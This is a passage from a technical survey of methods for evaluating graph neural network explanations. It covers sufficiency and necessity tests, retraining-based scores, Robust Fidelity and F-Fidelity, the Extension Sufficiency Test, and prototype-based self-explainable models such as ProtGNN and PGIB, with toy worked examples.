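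Amara and colleagues also compared rankings of explainers. On all but one of their datasets with known answers, the known answer got a sufficiency score of only about 0.5. On BA-2motifs, random edge scores did best of all. That comparison wasn't quite fair, because they cut the real explainers' output down to the ten most important edges while the random scores covered the whole graph, which gave the random explanation an advantage in size. The known answer may score low because the network doesn't recognise the motif outside its usual surroundings, or because it never used the motif. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficiency score cannot distinguish between these two causes.

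The problem also affects explainers. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* that many explainers, like the tests, feed a subgraph to the network and measure the change in its output. If such an explainer and a keep-only test share the same error, a good score is weak evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues propose scoring explanations by robustness instead.

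Proszewska and Siddharth sample the rest of the graph partly to reduce this problem, but their samples still differ a good deal from the training graphs. If the explanation is the motif of a BA-2motifs graph, a sample for I1 keeps about ten of the 20 other nodes. An edge is kept only if both of its ends are, so about five of the 19 edges among those 20 nodes remain. The network then receives the intact motif with isolated nodes and short fragments around it.

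### Retraining on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval deals with unfamiliar graphs by making them familiar. Amara and colleagues take the edges that an explainer ranks highest, remove a fraction $t$ of them from every graph in both the training set and the test set, and fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs. The score is the error rate on the reduced test graphs:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

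They repeat this at each level of $t$, in steps of 0.1. The fine-tuned network has had the chance to adapt to smaller graphs, so if it still does badly, the likely cause is missing information. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the increases in error from one level to the next and gives the most weight to the early ones. Explainers that put the most informative edges first therefore score higher.

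Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers on six datasets and found that most were usually no better than a random choice of edges. Gradient-based methods did especially poorly, while GNNExplainer and most explainers that learn to generate subgraphs did better. This contradicts several earlier rankings. It also contrasts with Nerini and colleagues' node classification results, where Integrated Gradients lowered the output faster than random order at 94% of steps. The two findings are compatible because only one of the tests fine-tunes the network after the deletion.

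That difference is also the main objection to retraining, because the fine-tuned network is no longer the one that made the prediction. If the original network relied on the triangle in the roof of the house, a network trained on graphs without that triangle may learn to use something else and stay accurate. Amara and colleagues mention a related effect, in which accuracy stays level as correlated edges are removed one by one, then drops suddenly.

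A retrained network can also get information about the class from the pattern of deletions, as shown in earlier work on images that Zheng and colleagues cite in *F-Fidelity*. Something similar could happen on BA-2motifs. If an explainer correctly ranks the motif's edges first and the test removes five edges from every graph, house graphs keep 21 edges and ring graphs keep 20. A network that learns to count edges would still classify every graph correctly, and the correct explainer would look useless. Removing five random edges would leave the same counts, so the test could not distinguish the correct explainer from a random one.

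The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing twelve explainers at nine levels of deletion requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning for one architecture on one dataset. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend it for occasional checks of explainers and known answers rather than as a routine score.

### Deleting only a random part

Zheng and colleagues' Robust Fidelity leaves the network alone and makes smaller changes to the graph. To measure necessity, they delete a random fraction $\alpha^+$ of the explanation and average the result over many draws:

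$$\mathrm{RFid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i) = y_i] - P\big(f(\chi^+(G_i)) = y_i\big)\Big)$$

where $\chi^+(G_i)$ is the graph after the random deletion. For sufficiency, they delete a random fraction $\alpha^-$ of everything outside the explanation. Setting both fractions to 1 gives back the original scores.

Deleting less keeps the graph closer to the training data but weakens the test. Suppose we apply the method to nodes and set both fractions to one fifth. The explanation with nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 then loses one of the five nodes outside it, and the answer changes only if that node is node 4. Its sufficiency is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.5 for I1 and 0 for the keep-only test. The correct explanation scores 1 in all three, so the gap between it and the wrong explanation is smaller here and takes more draws to detect.

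Zheng and colleagues tested the method by adding wrong edges to known answers and removing right ones. Their project page, *Robust fidelity*, shows how the scores change as they do this on BA-2motifs and a dataset called TreeCycles. They report that the new scores agree better with the distance from the known answer than the original scores do. This is good evidence only if the network uses the known answer, which is doubtful for BA-2motifs.

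Unlike retraining, the method works on a network that one can query but not modify. But it requires repeated runs, and the user must choose the two fractions. *F-Fidelity* also objects that a network may be so sensitive that even a small deletion makes its output unreliable, and that a fixed fraction of a large explanation is still a large deletion.

### Fine-tuning once on random deletions

*F-Fidelity* answers both objections by combining the two approaches. Zheng and colleagues make a copy of the network and fine-tune it on inputs from which they have deleted random parts, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input. They then run the partial deletion test on this copy, and never delete more than that fraction:

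$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the input, $s$ is the size of the explanation and $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ is the fraction the user asked for. The random deletions don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak an explainer's choices, and one fine-tuned copy serves for every comparison.

The cap also penalises surplus nodes. If an explanation marks the whole toy graph, deleting one fifth of it without a cap removes two of the ten nodes and changes the model's answer in 78% of draws. With the cap $\beta$ set to 0.1, the test deletes only one node and the figure falls to 50%. Zheng and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that if an explainer ranks nodes correctly, the score starts to fall once the explanation exceeds a certain size. That size matches the true explanation's size if the cap is low enough. On the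 toy graph, deleting one random node gives a score of 1 for the house, then 5/6, 5/7 and so on as the explanation grows. One could therefore use the score to choose a cut-off without knowing the true explanation.

The experiments cover images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation to create a known order from best to worst, then checked which scores recovered that order. These are the results for necessity on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, using explanations from the Grad-CAM method. A value of −1 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a reversed one.

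| Method | Agreement with the known order |
|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.81 |
| Retraining | 0.99 |
| Random partial deletion | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning and capped deletion | −0.60 |

Retraining ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. With another explainer on the same photographs, partial deletion gave a perfect ranking with or without fine-tuning. All four methods ranked sufficiency perfectly for both explainers, so the ranking errors in these experiments affected only necessity. On text, plain deletion did about as well as the more elaborate methods, apparently because the text models still worked well when words were missing.

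Zheng and colleagues recommend choosing a test only after deleting random parts of the inputs and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls, which takes little computation. The simple tests are probably adequate if accuracy barely falls, but their results mean little if it collapses. The drawback of fine-tuning is that one again evaluates a modified network, although training on random deletions should change its behaviour less than training on an explainer's choices.

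### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues turn unfamiliar data into the test itself. They reason that a subgraph which really causes the label should remain a good predictor when the data change. They therefore train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, and test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is its percentage gain in accuracy over an ordinary network:

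$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{guided}) - \mathrm{Perf}(\text{ordinary})}{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{ordinary})} \times 100\%$$

The study trained 11,200 networks, using two artificial datasets, two sets of molecules, four architectures and eight explainers. With GAT, the known answers scored above zero on every data split in the main comparison, from 0.01% to 10.58%. On a version of MUTAG with 4,592 molecules, most explainers also scored above zero, but much lower than the known answer.

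The scores are biased upwards, however, because Zhang and colleagues train on one quarter of the data range, test separately on each of the other three, and report only the highest result. If guidance made no difference and each result were equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative, the highest of three independent results would be positive seven times out of eight. The negative scores are therefore more informative than the positive ones. GIN did worse with guidance from the known answer than without it on two splits of one molecular dataset.

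In EGS, many explainers scored exactly zero on an artificial dataset in which the label depends on triangles. EGS takes the most common connected subgraph among an explainer's highest-scoring nodes and marks every place where this pattern occurs, rather than using each graph's own explanation. For the triangle data, the pattern was often only a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so EGS marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect. Because EGS tests a general pattern drawn from instance-level explanations, it can miss a good explanation of a single graph.

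EGS also measures something different from the other remedies. If a network relies on an accidental feature of its training data, a faithful explanation will show that feature, and a new network guided by that explanation will generalise badly. The explanation would then score poorly on EGS even though it describes the original network correctly. EGS is therefore more useful to a chemist who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic than to an auditor who wants to know what a particular network responded to.

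### What it means to remove an edge

All these remedies depend on a shared definition of removal. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with keeping them at a weight of zero, and the three best explainers by sufficiency differed between the two procedures on all but one dataset. Di Mauro and colleagues studied the question systematically, using their distinction between removing an edge (structural deletion) and blocking only its message (message suppression).

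If a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 0 from three neighbours, each message has weight 1/3 and the result is 3. Structural deletion of the edges carrying 3 and 0 leaves the node with one neighbour, whose message gets weight 1, so the result rises to 6. Message suppression on the same edges keeps the remaining message's weight at 1/3, so the result falls to 2.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree whenever a message of zero has no effect on the aggregate and the weights don't depend on which edges exist. GIN with sum aggregation meets both conditions, so the study used it as a control. This holds only if isolated nodes stay in the graph, as they did in the study. GCN and GATv2 fail the second condition because they recalculate their weights when the edges change.

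The experiment used nine datasets and networks with two to five layers. For each network, Integrated Gradients produced one edge ranking based on structural deletion and another based on message suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues then scored both rankings under both procedures. They removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in steps and measured the area under the curve of the output's decline, a form of necessity test. If $F_{SM}$ is the score of the structural ranking under message suppression, and the other three scores follow the same pattern, the quantity of interest is

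$$D = (F_{SS} - F_{MS}) + (F_{MM} - F_{SM})$$

The first bracket is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and the second is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. $D$ is zero if the gap between the two rankings doesn't depend on the procedure.

On all nine GIN controls, the two procedures agreed to within about 0.00001. For GCN and GATv2, $D$ was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture that had usable networks. In nine of them, each ranking did better under its own procedure. For example, for GCN on Mutagenicity, the structural ranking led by 0.89 under structural deletion and trailed by 0.22 under message suppression. In these cases, which ranking is better depends on the procedure used, and many papers don't report it.

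The exception was GCN on BA-2motifs, where the estimate of $D$ was positive for networks with two layers and negative for deeper ones. But it became positive for the deeper networks too when Di Mauro and colleagues used the predicted probability instead of the raw output, or treated the two directions of each edge as one unit.

GNNExplainer is affected too. Its version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, learns its mask by scaling messages after the network has set its weights, whereas many evaluations delete edges from the graph itself. When Di Mauro and colleagues held GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changed only the evaluation, the scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, though not always in the same direction.

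The right procedure depends on the question. Structural deletion shows what the network would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, though the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. Message suppression is better for testing whether information passing along the bond mattered, but it puts the network into internal states that never occurred in training. Evaluators should state which procedure they used, which output they measured and whether they removed edges in one direction or both. If the question doesn't settle which procedure to use, they should report results from both.

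### Comparing different networks

The drop in raw output is a reasonable score for explainers applied to a single trained network. Proszewska and Siddharth argue that it becomes unreliable across networks, because networks differ in the scale of their outputs and in their decision boundaries.

Suppose a network gives scores of 1 for "house" and 0 for "no house", and deleting the explanation swaps them. A second network is identical except that its last layer multiplies both scores by ten. The two networks always predict the same class and use the graph in the same way, but the raw score for "house" falls by 1 in the first and by 10 in the second. The probability of "house" also falls by different amounts, 0.46 in the first and almost 1 in the second. Counting changes of class gives the same result for both networks, which is why I1 and I2 use the predicted class.

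Checking only whether the predicted class changes is a coarser measure than the change in probability. If the probability of "house" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the class stays the same and the fall isn't counted, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full. Averaging over many samples and graphs recovers some of the lost detail, but probabilities remain more informative for comparing several explanations of one network.

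Counting class changes also doesn't make scores fully comparable across networks, because some networks change their predicted class after almost any deletion. Such a network will get a high necessity score for any explanation, much as the tail of the toy graph got an I2 of 0.97. One can correct for this by running the same tests on random subgraphs of the same size and reporting how far the explanation's scores exceed theirs, separately for each network and each class.

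## Subgraphs that pass the tests and still mislead

A subgraph can pass a sufficiency test, and even a necessity test, and still misrepresent how a network works. It may be too small to show what the network requires, or it may encode the label while being unrelated to the evidence the network used.

### The smallest subgraph with the same label

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues compare two definitions of an explanation. A trivial explanation of a graph $G$ is a subgraph $R$ that gets the same label as $G$, where no smaller subgraph does. (Azzolin and colleagues renamed it a "minimal explanation" in the published version.) A prime implicant explanation has to keep the label whatever else of the graph one adds back:

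$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

In addition, no smaller part of $R$ may have this property. A graph can have several explanations of either kind.

Suppose one classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" if every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle, although their rules differ.

| Classifier | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
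|---|---|---|
| Some edge exists | Any one edge | Any one edge |
| Every node has an edge | Any one edge | Any two edges |

In a three-node graph, a single edge with its two end nodes satisfies "every node has an edge", so it is a trivial explanation. But adding back the third node without its edges changes the answer to "no". If the explanation instead has two edges that cover all three nodes, nothing we add back can leave a node without an edge.

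A trivial explanation of a "no" output can miss the node that caused it. Suppose a graph has nodes a, b and c, with an edge only between a and b. The classifier "every node has an edge" outputs "no" because of node c. Any single node on its own also gets a "no", so node a is as good a trivial explanation as node c, although only node c is a prime implicant explanation.

The weaker definition matters because common self-explainable GNNs are trained to meet it. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, such a network reaches the lowest possible training loss exactly when its explanations are trivial, because once every prediction is right, only the size penalty is left to reduce. They expect similar results for many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

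### Pooling subgraphs

Collecting the trivial explanations of every graph that both classifiers label "yes" would give the same set of single edges for each classifier. A model-level explanation built from that set would be "an edge" in both cases. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that pooled subgraphs can fail to distinguish two different classifiers, even though every subgraph meets the definition. They cite the method published with BAMultiShapes as an example of such pooling.

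Test accuracy may not distinguish the two classifiers either. They disagree only on graphs that contain both an edge and an isolated node, so their predictions would always match on a dataset of connected graphs.

Prime implicant explanations do separate them, but can be large. An explanation for "every node has an edge" must include an edge at every node, so it grows with the graph. On the toy graph, the smallest one has five edges (1-4, 2-5, 3-6, 7-8 and 9-10).

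Prime implicant explanations also take a lot of computation to check. To confirm that the house is one for the idealised classifier, you would have to run the classifier on all 144 subgraphs of the toy graph that contain the house. With a tail of 20 nodes instead of five, there would be about 268 million. *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* (2025), which applies the idea to chemical reactions, notes that trying every subgraph is impractical for this reason. The definition for graphs already reduces the work by considering only additions from the same graph, so the guarantee doesn't cover the same subgraph when it appears in a different graph.

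### Sufficient but not necessary

Trivial explanations can also score zero for faithfulness. Let $p$ be the probability that a random change outside the explanation changes the label, and $q$ the probability that a random change inside it does. Azzolin and colleagues then use

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = e^{-p}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-q}$$

and take the harmonic mean of the two as the degree of faithfulness. They describe 1 as the top necessity score, but with these formulas necessity can't exceed 0.63 and faithfulness can't exceed 0.77, so a score of 0.7 is close to perfect.

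Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a graph has at least one edge, and the explanation for its answer on the toy graph is edge 1-2. While that edge remains, no change elsewhere can alter the answer, so sufficiency is 1. But deleting edge 1-2 leaves ten other edges and the answer is still "yes", so necessity is 0, and so is faithfulness. Only an explanation with all eleven edges would have a necessity above zero.

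In general, an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency if it contains a prime implicant explanation. Its necessity is above zero only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation. In a graph with two separate houses, marking one whole house gives a necessity of zero, because the other house is enough for the idealised classifier to make the same prediction. Marking only the top of each roof gives a necessity above zero, even though it doesn't show a whole house.

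### Where the definitions agree

If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever a certain motif is present, a trivial explanation of a "yes" is also a prime implicant explanation. The house in the toy graph is both. Azzolin and colleagues see this as support for using self-explainable GNNs on motif tasks, which include many practical tasks.

Their guarantee applies only to "yes" predictions. When the idealised classifier predicts "no house", any single node meets both definitions but is uninformative.

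Rules that depend on something being absent can again lead the definitions to different subgraphs. In BAMultiShapes, a graph with a house, a grid and a wheel belongs to class 0. A classifier that followed the dataset's rule would also put a single node in class 0, so one node is a trivial explanation. The prime implicant explanation consists of all three motifs, because if it left out part of any motif, adding back the other two in full would give class 1.

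Subgraphs are also a poor way to explain counting tasks. If the task is to decide whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, a rule such as "more blue than red" is a much clearer explanation than any set of marked nodes. For counting tasks, Azzolin and colleagues propose a network with two channels, a self-explainable GNN and a simple linear rule over the summed node features. On the colour task, the network relied on the rule. Its accuracy stayed at 99–100% without the GNN channel but fell to 50% without the rule. On MUTAG, it used only the GNN channel.

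### Why a perfect score can be useless

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the network's output and every change inside it does.

For an injective GNN, which never gives different inputs the same vector, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. For a single node's label, it is everything within message-passing range of that node. In the stripped-down GIN, for example, deleting edge 9-10, the one furthest from the house, lowers the output on the toy graph from 106 to 98, so an explanation without that edge can't be strictly faithful. A strictly faithful explanation is therefore uninformative, because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

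This result concerns changes in predicted probabilities. A test that counts only changes of class can still score a smaller subgraph higher, because many deletions shift the probability without changing the class. The proof also doesn't extend to self-explainable GNNs, where a small subgraph can in principle be strictly faithful.

For ordinary GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues suggest looking for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. A high faithfulness score is therefore useful only when considered together with the explanation's size.

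Some necessity scores don't reveal surplus edges. In a test with GSAT, Azzolin and colleagues used the top 30% of edges by score as the explanation, and then the top 90%. When they deleted each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, the necessity score barely changed, from 18 to 21. When they deleted a fixed number of edges, it fell from 54 to 34, because more of the deletions hit edges that didn't matter. They base that number on the average graph size in the dataset, so that it doesn't grow with the explanation.

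The changes used to test sufficiency can also affect how networks rank. On one motif dataset, GSAT ranked second when the changes included replacing a subgraph's surroundings with those from another graph, but first when they only deleted edges, though the gaps were small. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) adds that sufficiency under deletion is always achievable but can be "completely vacuous".

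### Subgraphs that encode the label

The selector in a self-explainable GNN receives the whole graph, so it can predict the label itself and pass on a subgraph that encodes it. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* found in 2023 that the faithfulness of these networks varied greatly between datasets, so they could hardly be called faithful by design.

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues give a simple example. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only needs to learn that violet means class 1 and green means class 0.

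This network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations are misleading. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so their presence can't reveal the class. The network uses the red and blue nodes, none of which appear in the explanations. Swapping green and violet throughout would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. A single node is the smallest possible explanation, so it has the lowest size penalty. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT, SMGNN and three other self-explainable GNNs can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations of this kind. This goes further than their result on trivial explanations because it assumes only that the classifier has learned the code, not that it can label any graph correctly by itself.

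The usual tests can miss the problem. Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so that the network marks the green node:

| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the green node | With no red or blue nodes left, the counts are tied and the answer is still class 0 | Passes as sufficient |
| Delete the green node | The classifier no longer receives its code and becomes uncertain | Passes as necessary |
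| Delete edges elsewhere | The counts stay the same, and so does the answer | Passes as sufficient |
| Keep the green node and a random half of the rest (I1) | Blue outnumbers red in 3 of 16 samples on average | Scores 0.81 |

The necessity test fails for any such code because the classifier does depend on it. Removing the code changes the output, no matter how little the code has to do with the evidence.

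### Taking the worst case

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers subgraphs that contain the explanation and takes the largest change in the output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In practice, EST draws a limited number of random subgraphs by removing both nodes and edges outside the explanation. It resembles I1, but I1 averages over the samples while EST rejects an explanation if a single sample changes the answer. For the graph with three red and two blue nodes, 50 samples would almost certainly be enough to reject the green node.

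If EST could check every possible subgraph, it would accept all prime implicant explanations and reject trivial explanations that aren't also prime implicant ones. It would also reject explanations that don't produce the right label on their own, such as the violet node.

Developers can also train networks to produce label-encoding explanations on purpose, and Azzolin and colleagues used such networks to compare tests on explanations known to be bad. The explanations marked green or violet nodes in the colour task, background patches in images of handwritten digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms in the MUTAG set of 4,337 molecules, and punctuation in short texts. Each test could make up to 50 changes per graph, and rejected an explanation if any change produced the wrong response. The table shows the percentage of bad explanations rejected, as a range over three types of network (SMGNN, GSAT and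 DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes).

| Test | Colours | Digits | MUTAG | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest for another graph's | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Randomly change the relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
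| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only test that never does very badly, but it misses about half of the bad explanations in the colour task and between 38% and 51% in the texts. Two older tests each beat it by one percentage point on one network.

Random sampling probably accounts for many of the misses in the colour task. If a graph has 40 red nodes and 10 blue ones, only about three samples in a million contain more blue than red, so 50 samples will almost never expose the green node. More samples help somewhat. For GSAT on the colour task, the rejection rate rose to about 65% as the number of samples increased, while the other tests improved little or levelled off at about 17%. A deliberate change can work much better than a random one; for example, deleting all the red nodes from this graph would change the answer at once.

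On MUTAG, swapping the rest of the graph scored slightly higher than EST (99% against 94–97%). But a test that rejected every explanation would score 100%, so Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that contained all the relevant information, such as every red node when red was in the majority. The swap test wrongly rejected 76–93% of these in the colour task and 35–86% in the digits, compared with about 1% and 1–7% for EST. They didn't run this check on MUTAG, so it is unclear how much of either test's high score there comes from rejecting good and bad explanations alike.

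EST can wrongly flag good explanations as bad because some of its samples are unlike the training graphs. Azzolin and colleagues accept these errors to catch more bad explanations. Even an explanation that marks the whole graph passes EST, just as it passes I1.

An explanation can also match the known answer and still mislead. In another experiment with digits, the explanations marked the digit almost perfectly but left out two coloured patches that the networks also relied on. Giving the patches the colours of a different digit reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. EST rejected only 51–54% of these explanations.

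### Bad explanations from ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks with their usual losses, rather than training them to mislead. In the colour task, all three types of network were at least 98% accurate, yet EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations, 70% of DIR's and 87% of SMGNN's. One DIR network gave the violet node as its explanation for one class and usually a single blue node for the other. The test that keeps only the explanation rejected none of this network's explanations, while EST rejected 47%.

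One of the GSAT networks marked about one red node for class 0 and one blue node for class 1. These colours are relevant, but a single node doesn't show that the network has to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes. EST rejected 59% of this network's explanations, while a test that keeps only the explanation rejected about 1%.

The problem also occurred outside the colour task. SMGNN was 87% accurate on the digits but marked mostly background, and EST rejected almost all of its explanations. On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN often marked single atoms that carry little information about mutagenicity, and EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations and 75% of SMGNN's. The MUTAG results are harder to interpret because nobody knows exactly which parts of the molecules the networks should use.

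Other networks did well. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. SMGNN marked emotional words in the texts, and EST rejected 4% of its explanations. GSAT's rejection rate on the texts was zero, but only because it marked every word.

These experiments don't show how common the problem is in practice, because Azzolin and colleagues chose some of the settings to produce small explanations. For example, they reduced the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% for the colour task. But GSAT used its standard settings, so strong pressure for small explanations isn't the only cause.

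A simple check to run on a self-explainable GNN before EST is to count how often the marked pattern occurs in graphs of each class. If the pattern is equally common in all of them, as the green and violet nodes are, the network can't have used its presence to tell the classes apart.

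## Patterns built into the model: prototypes and graph filters

One can inspect the patterns that a prototype network or a graph kernel network has learned without choosing an input, so these models come with model-level explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth describe both designs as three functions applied in turn:

$$f(G) = f_{\text{pred}}\big(f_{\text{agg}}(f_{\text{sim}}(G))\big)$$

The function $f_{\text{sim}}$ scores the similarity between pieces of the input graph and each pattern, $f_{\text{agg}}$ merges the scores for each pattern into one number, and $f_{\text{pred}}$ predicts the class from those numbers. Three models illustrate the main choices:

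| | ProtGNN | KerGNN | GKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a pattern | A vector | A graph with continuous edge weights and node features | An ordinary graph |
| Part of the input compared | The whole graph or a sampled subgraph | The neighbourhood of each node | The neighbourhood of each node |
| Similarity | Closeness of two vectors | Random walk kernel | Any graph kernel |
| Aggregation | Maximum | Sum or average | Sum |
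| Prediction | Linear layer | Small neural network | Small neural network |
| How to draw a pattern | Find the nearest training subgraph | Drop the weak edges | Draw it as it is |

A pattern affects the prediction only through its similarity scores, so a drawing of the pattern is misleading if graphs that don't resemble it can also score highly.

### Comparing a graph with learned vectors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, add a layer of prototypes to an ordinary GNN. The GNN turns the input graph into a single vector $h$, and each prototype $p_k$ is a vector of the same length. Their similarity is

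$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, h) = \log\frac{\lVert p_k - h\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert p_k - h\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, as in the experiments, two identical vectors score 9.2. The score falls to 4.6 at a distance of 0.1, to 0.7 at a distance of 1, and almost to zero at a distance of 10.

Each class has five prototypes, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of all the scores for each class. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. With these weights, one prototype at a distance of 0.1 adds more to its class's sum than another class's five prototypes, each at a distance of 1, add to theirs.

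Training minimises the classification error and penalties that pull each graph's vector towards a prototype of its own class and push it away from prototypes of other classes. Another penalty keeps prototypes of the same class from becoming too similar.

### Showing a vector as a subgraph

People can't read a prototype vector, so Zhang and colleagues periodically replace it with the vector of the nearest real subgraph, a step they call projection:

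$$p_k \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde h \in \mathcal{H}_k} \lVert \tilde h - p_k \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_k$ contains the GNN's vectors for subgraphs of the training graphs in the prototype's class. To find the subgraph nearest to the prototype, the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, and stops at five nodes. An NO₂ group has only three atoms, so a prototype that shows one must also show at least two other atoms. The search runs for 20 rounds, so it may miss the nearest subgraph.

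Immediately after projection, a prototype and its displayed subgraph have the same vector, but further training can move the prototype away. In the experiments, projection takes place every 50 epochs (passes through the training data), starting at epoch 150 of at most 500. Training can stop early, so the final network may come from before the first projection. If it comes from epoch 190, its prototypes have had 40 epochs to move since the last projection. Anyone with access to the network can check whether the two still match by computing the distance between each prototype and the vector of its displayed subgraph.

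Even when a graph's vector matches the prototype exactly, other graphs may have the same vector. In the stripped-down GIN, the house alone gives an output of 59. So does a seven-node tree in which one node has four neighbours and two of those have one further neighbour each. A prototype with this value could be shown as either graph, depending on which one the search found. The stripped-down GIN exaggerates the problem because its output is a single number, while the vectors in ProtGNN contain 128. Exact ties between different graphs should be much rarer in ProtGNN, but near ties may not be.

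A single example also doesn't show which of its properties matter. A molecule fragment with a ring and an NO₂ group may be close to the prototype because of the ring, the nitrogen atom or its size. Showing several of the nearest subgraphs would help separate these possibilities. They should include subgraphs from other classes, which the projection step ignores even if they are closer.

*Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) presents PxGNN, which trains a generator to produce prototype graphs instead of searching for subgraphs. As with XGNN, the generated graphs may not be real ones.

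### Finding the matching part of the input

The basic ProtGNN compares prototypes with the vector of the whole input graph, so it doesn't show which part of the input matched. An extended version, ProtGNN+, selects a subgraph for each prototype. A small neural network gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; p_k])\big)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the GNN's vectors for the two nodes. This is close to PGExplainer's scoring network, but with the prototype as an additional input. Training adjusts the network so that the weighted subgraph is as similar as possible to the prototype, with a penalty if the edge weights add up to more than ten. Below that total, nothing favours a smaller subgraph. The weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so the problems of soft masks apply here too.

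Selecting subgraphs this way makes training practical. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, training took 178 seconds for a GCN, 506 for ProtGNN and 633 for ProtGNN+. Using tree search to select the subgraphs took more than two hours.

ProtGNN+ predicts from the selected subgraphs, so its predictions can differ from ProtGNN's. Zhang and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the subgraphs' vectors stay close enough to the whole graph's vector and the scores of the top two classes differ by at least

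$$2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how close the vectors must be. With five prototypes per class, the required gap is at least 6.9 for any $\delta$. In a task with two classes, the theorem therefore covers only predictions with a probability of about 99.9% or more.

Zhang and colleagues call their explanations "always faithful" because the explanations are part of the computation. This is true of the similarity scores and their weights, since the weighted scores add up exactly to the score of each class, but not of the drawings. An ordinary GNN still computes the vectors, and we can't see why it places two graphs close together.

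### Comparing prototypes with a selected part

In *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, Seo, Kim and Park argue that comparing whole graphs leads to poor prototypes. In their example from MUTAG, ProtGNN's prototypes for mutagenic molecules contain many rings but leave out NO₂. Zhang and colleagues, though, show prototypes that contain both rings and NO₂. Both groups rely on drawings of a few molecules. The number of fused rings is also related to mutagenicity, so a ring in a prototype isn't necessarily a mistake.

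PGIB, a model by Seo and colleagues, first selects a key subgraph. It gives each node a probability of being kept and replaces the vectors of the nodes it drops with random noise. It then pools the vectors and compares the result with the prototypes, using ProtGNN's similarity formula. A penalty limits how much information from the whole graph the subgraph keeps.

The stripped-down GIN with sum pooling shows how the three models differ. Suppose a prototype has been projected onto the house, so its value is 59, and the input is the toy graph. For ProtGNN+ and PGIB, suppose the model selects exactly nodes 1 to 5:

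| Model | What it compares with the prototype | Value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | The whole toy graph | 106 | 47 |
| PGIB, leaving out the noise | The values of nodes 1 to 5, computed in the whole graph | 65 | 6 |
| ProtGNN+ | The house, run through the GNN by itself | 59 | 0 |

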